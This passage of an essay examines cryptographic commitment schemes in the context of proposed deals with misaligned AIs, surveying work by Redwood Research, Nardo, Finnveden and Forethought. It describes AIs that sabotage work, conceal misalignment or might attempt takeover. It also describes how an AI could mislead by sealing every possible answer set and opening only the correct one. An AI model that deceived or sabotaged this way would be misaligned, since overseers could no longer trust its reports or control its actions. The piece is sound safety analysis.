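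An attacker who has broken the scheme can avoid revealing the break by never using the attack where somebody else holds a conflicting opening. The AI with the sealed forecast can do this if it uses a Pedersen commitment, because it reveals only one opening, to the right answer, and nobody else knows the original. Fail-stop evidence therefore protects people when they commit, but it can't replace unconditional binding when the AI commits.

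### What proposals for deals with AIs rely on

Several researchers have proposed that people make deals with misaligned AIs. Stastny and colleagues at Redwood Research consider "early" AIs, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In their proposal, the AI company would donate money to a foundation that served the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging its work and report security flaws. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept the deal.

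They call credible commitments a "fundamental bottleneck", but they mean promises that the AI has reason to believe, not sealed values. AIs are not legal persons and cannot enforce contracts, so the foundation's trustees would act for them. Companies could also build a reputation by making small deals that pay out immediately. If the AI thinks it has only a 50% chance of being paid, the company could double the payment to compensate, though an implausibly large offer would look suspicious.

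*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies more on individuals. The AI names people it trusts, and the company signs an ordinary contract with each of them. These people publicly recommend that the AI work for the company, and the company pays them if the AI does so safely. They promise the AI that they will spend the money as it wishes. Courts would enforce the contracts but not these personal promises. In the discussion below the proposal, Nardo expects "most of the credibility oomph" to come from people who keep their promises rather than from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

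Mikhail Samin objected that the AI cannot easily verify that the contract exists, because the company might be faking everything the AI sees. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem. An AI that explores the internet freely would be harder to deceive than one that sees only filtered text, but also harder for people to monitor.

Companies routinely test AIs in made-up situations, so an AI has good reason to doubt any offer it receives. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden suggests that a company choose a special string of text and never lie to an AI in a conversation that contains it. The company would filter the string out of messages from outsiders. It would also promise not to deceive AIs about deals, and to compensate them for harm they suffer by helping people.

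Finnveden considered using a digital signature instead to show that a message really comes from the company, but knew of no scheme that a language model could check in a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token. The model would need an outside tool, and the company could tamper with that tool about as easily as with the filter. Commitments have the same weakness. If the AI uses the company's software to check an opening, its protection depends on the company's honesty as well as on the hard problem.

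Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns the string into a pair of tags and adds procedures to protect them. Only designated staff could use the tags. The company would log each use, a compliance officer would publish quarterly reports, and whistleblowers would be protected. The draft allows false statements between the tags in two cases: text used for a model's initial training, and tests of some models that have learned not to trust the tags.

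A program that both sides can inspect can also make a promise believable. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* addresses AI agents that would all gain by cooperating but may not, because none can see what the others intend. Earlier theory had the agents read one another's source code. Ondras instead routes them through a shared wrapper, formalised in Lean, that holds them to what they declare. Such a program can enforce only what its programmers wrote down, and people who control the system can override it. In 2016, an attacker exploited a bug to take about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's users then changed the ledger's rules to return the money.

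The choice between hiding and binding therefore matters little to most of these proposals as they stand. The AI's main doubts are whether people will pay and whether it is seeing the real world, and no commitment scheme can settle either.

The choice matters more for the records these deals would depend on. Researchers at Redwood and Forethought want companies to save model weights and conversations so investigators can later work out what an AI did and what it deserves. The AI would want to know that nobody had edited these files. A company could publish a hash of them, but Finnveden expects "millions of aligned superintelligences" might eventually help with the investigation, and by then the company might also have an AI that could find collisions.

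In this case people are weak when they commit but may be strong by the time they open the commitment, so the AI can reasonably ask for unconditional binding. The company could provide it by giving the foundation an encrypted copy of the files and a statistically binding commitment to the key, if the company accepted the risk that somebody might eventually break the encryption.

### Refusing to open, and breaking a promise

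Even a perfectly binding commitment does not force the AI to open it. In the sealed negotiation, whichever side opens second can read the other's secret and then refuse to reveal its own. The developers should therefore ask the AI to open first, though the AI has the same reason to want them to go first.

An AI that can choose what to open can also mislead people without equivocating. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. The AI could seal each set in a separate commitment, wait for the results and open only the one that was entirely right. To prevent this, people can allow only one commitment for the ten questions and count it as wrong if the AI does not open it on time.

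Unlike a perfectly hiding commitment, a binding one contains the value, so people may even be able to open it themselves. Dan Boneh and Moni Naor proposed "timed commitments" in 2000, which the receiver can force open with a known amount of computation. A crude version would use Naor's earlier scheme with a 60-bit seed. A thousand machines, each testing a billion seeds a second, would find the seed within about 13 days. If no seed matched, people would know that the AI had sent something it could never open.

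Opening a sealed promise doesn't make anyone keep it either, as with Bob's note about the $100. Stastny and colleagues accept that the AI also has a commitment problem, since it cannot easily show that it won't attempt a takeover. They hope that paying the AI only if people remain in control will give it a reason to cooperate.

In the discussion of Nardo's proposal, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir objected that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain far more by breaking such a deal. Nardo replied that the scheme was for AIs without a decisive advantage over people: "Think Claude-5 or -6, not -100 or -1000."
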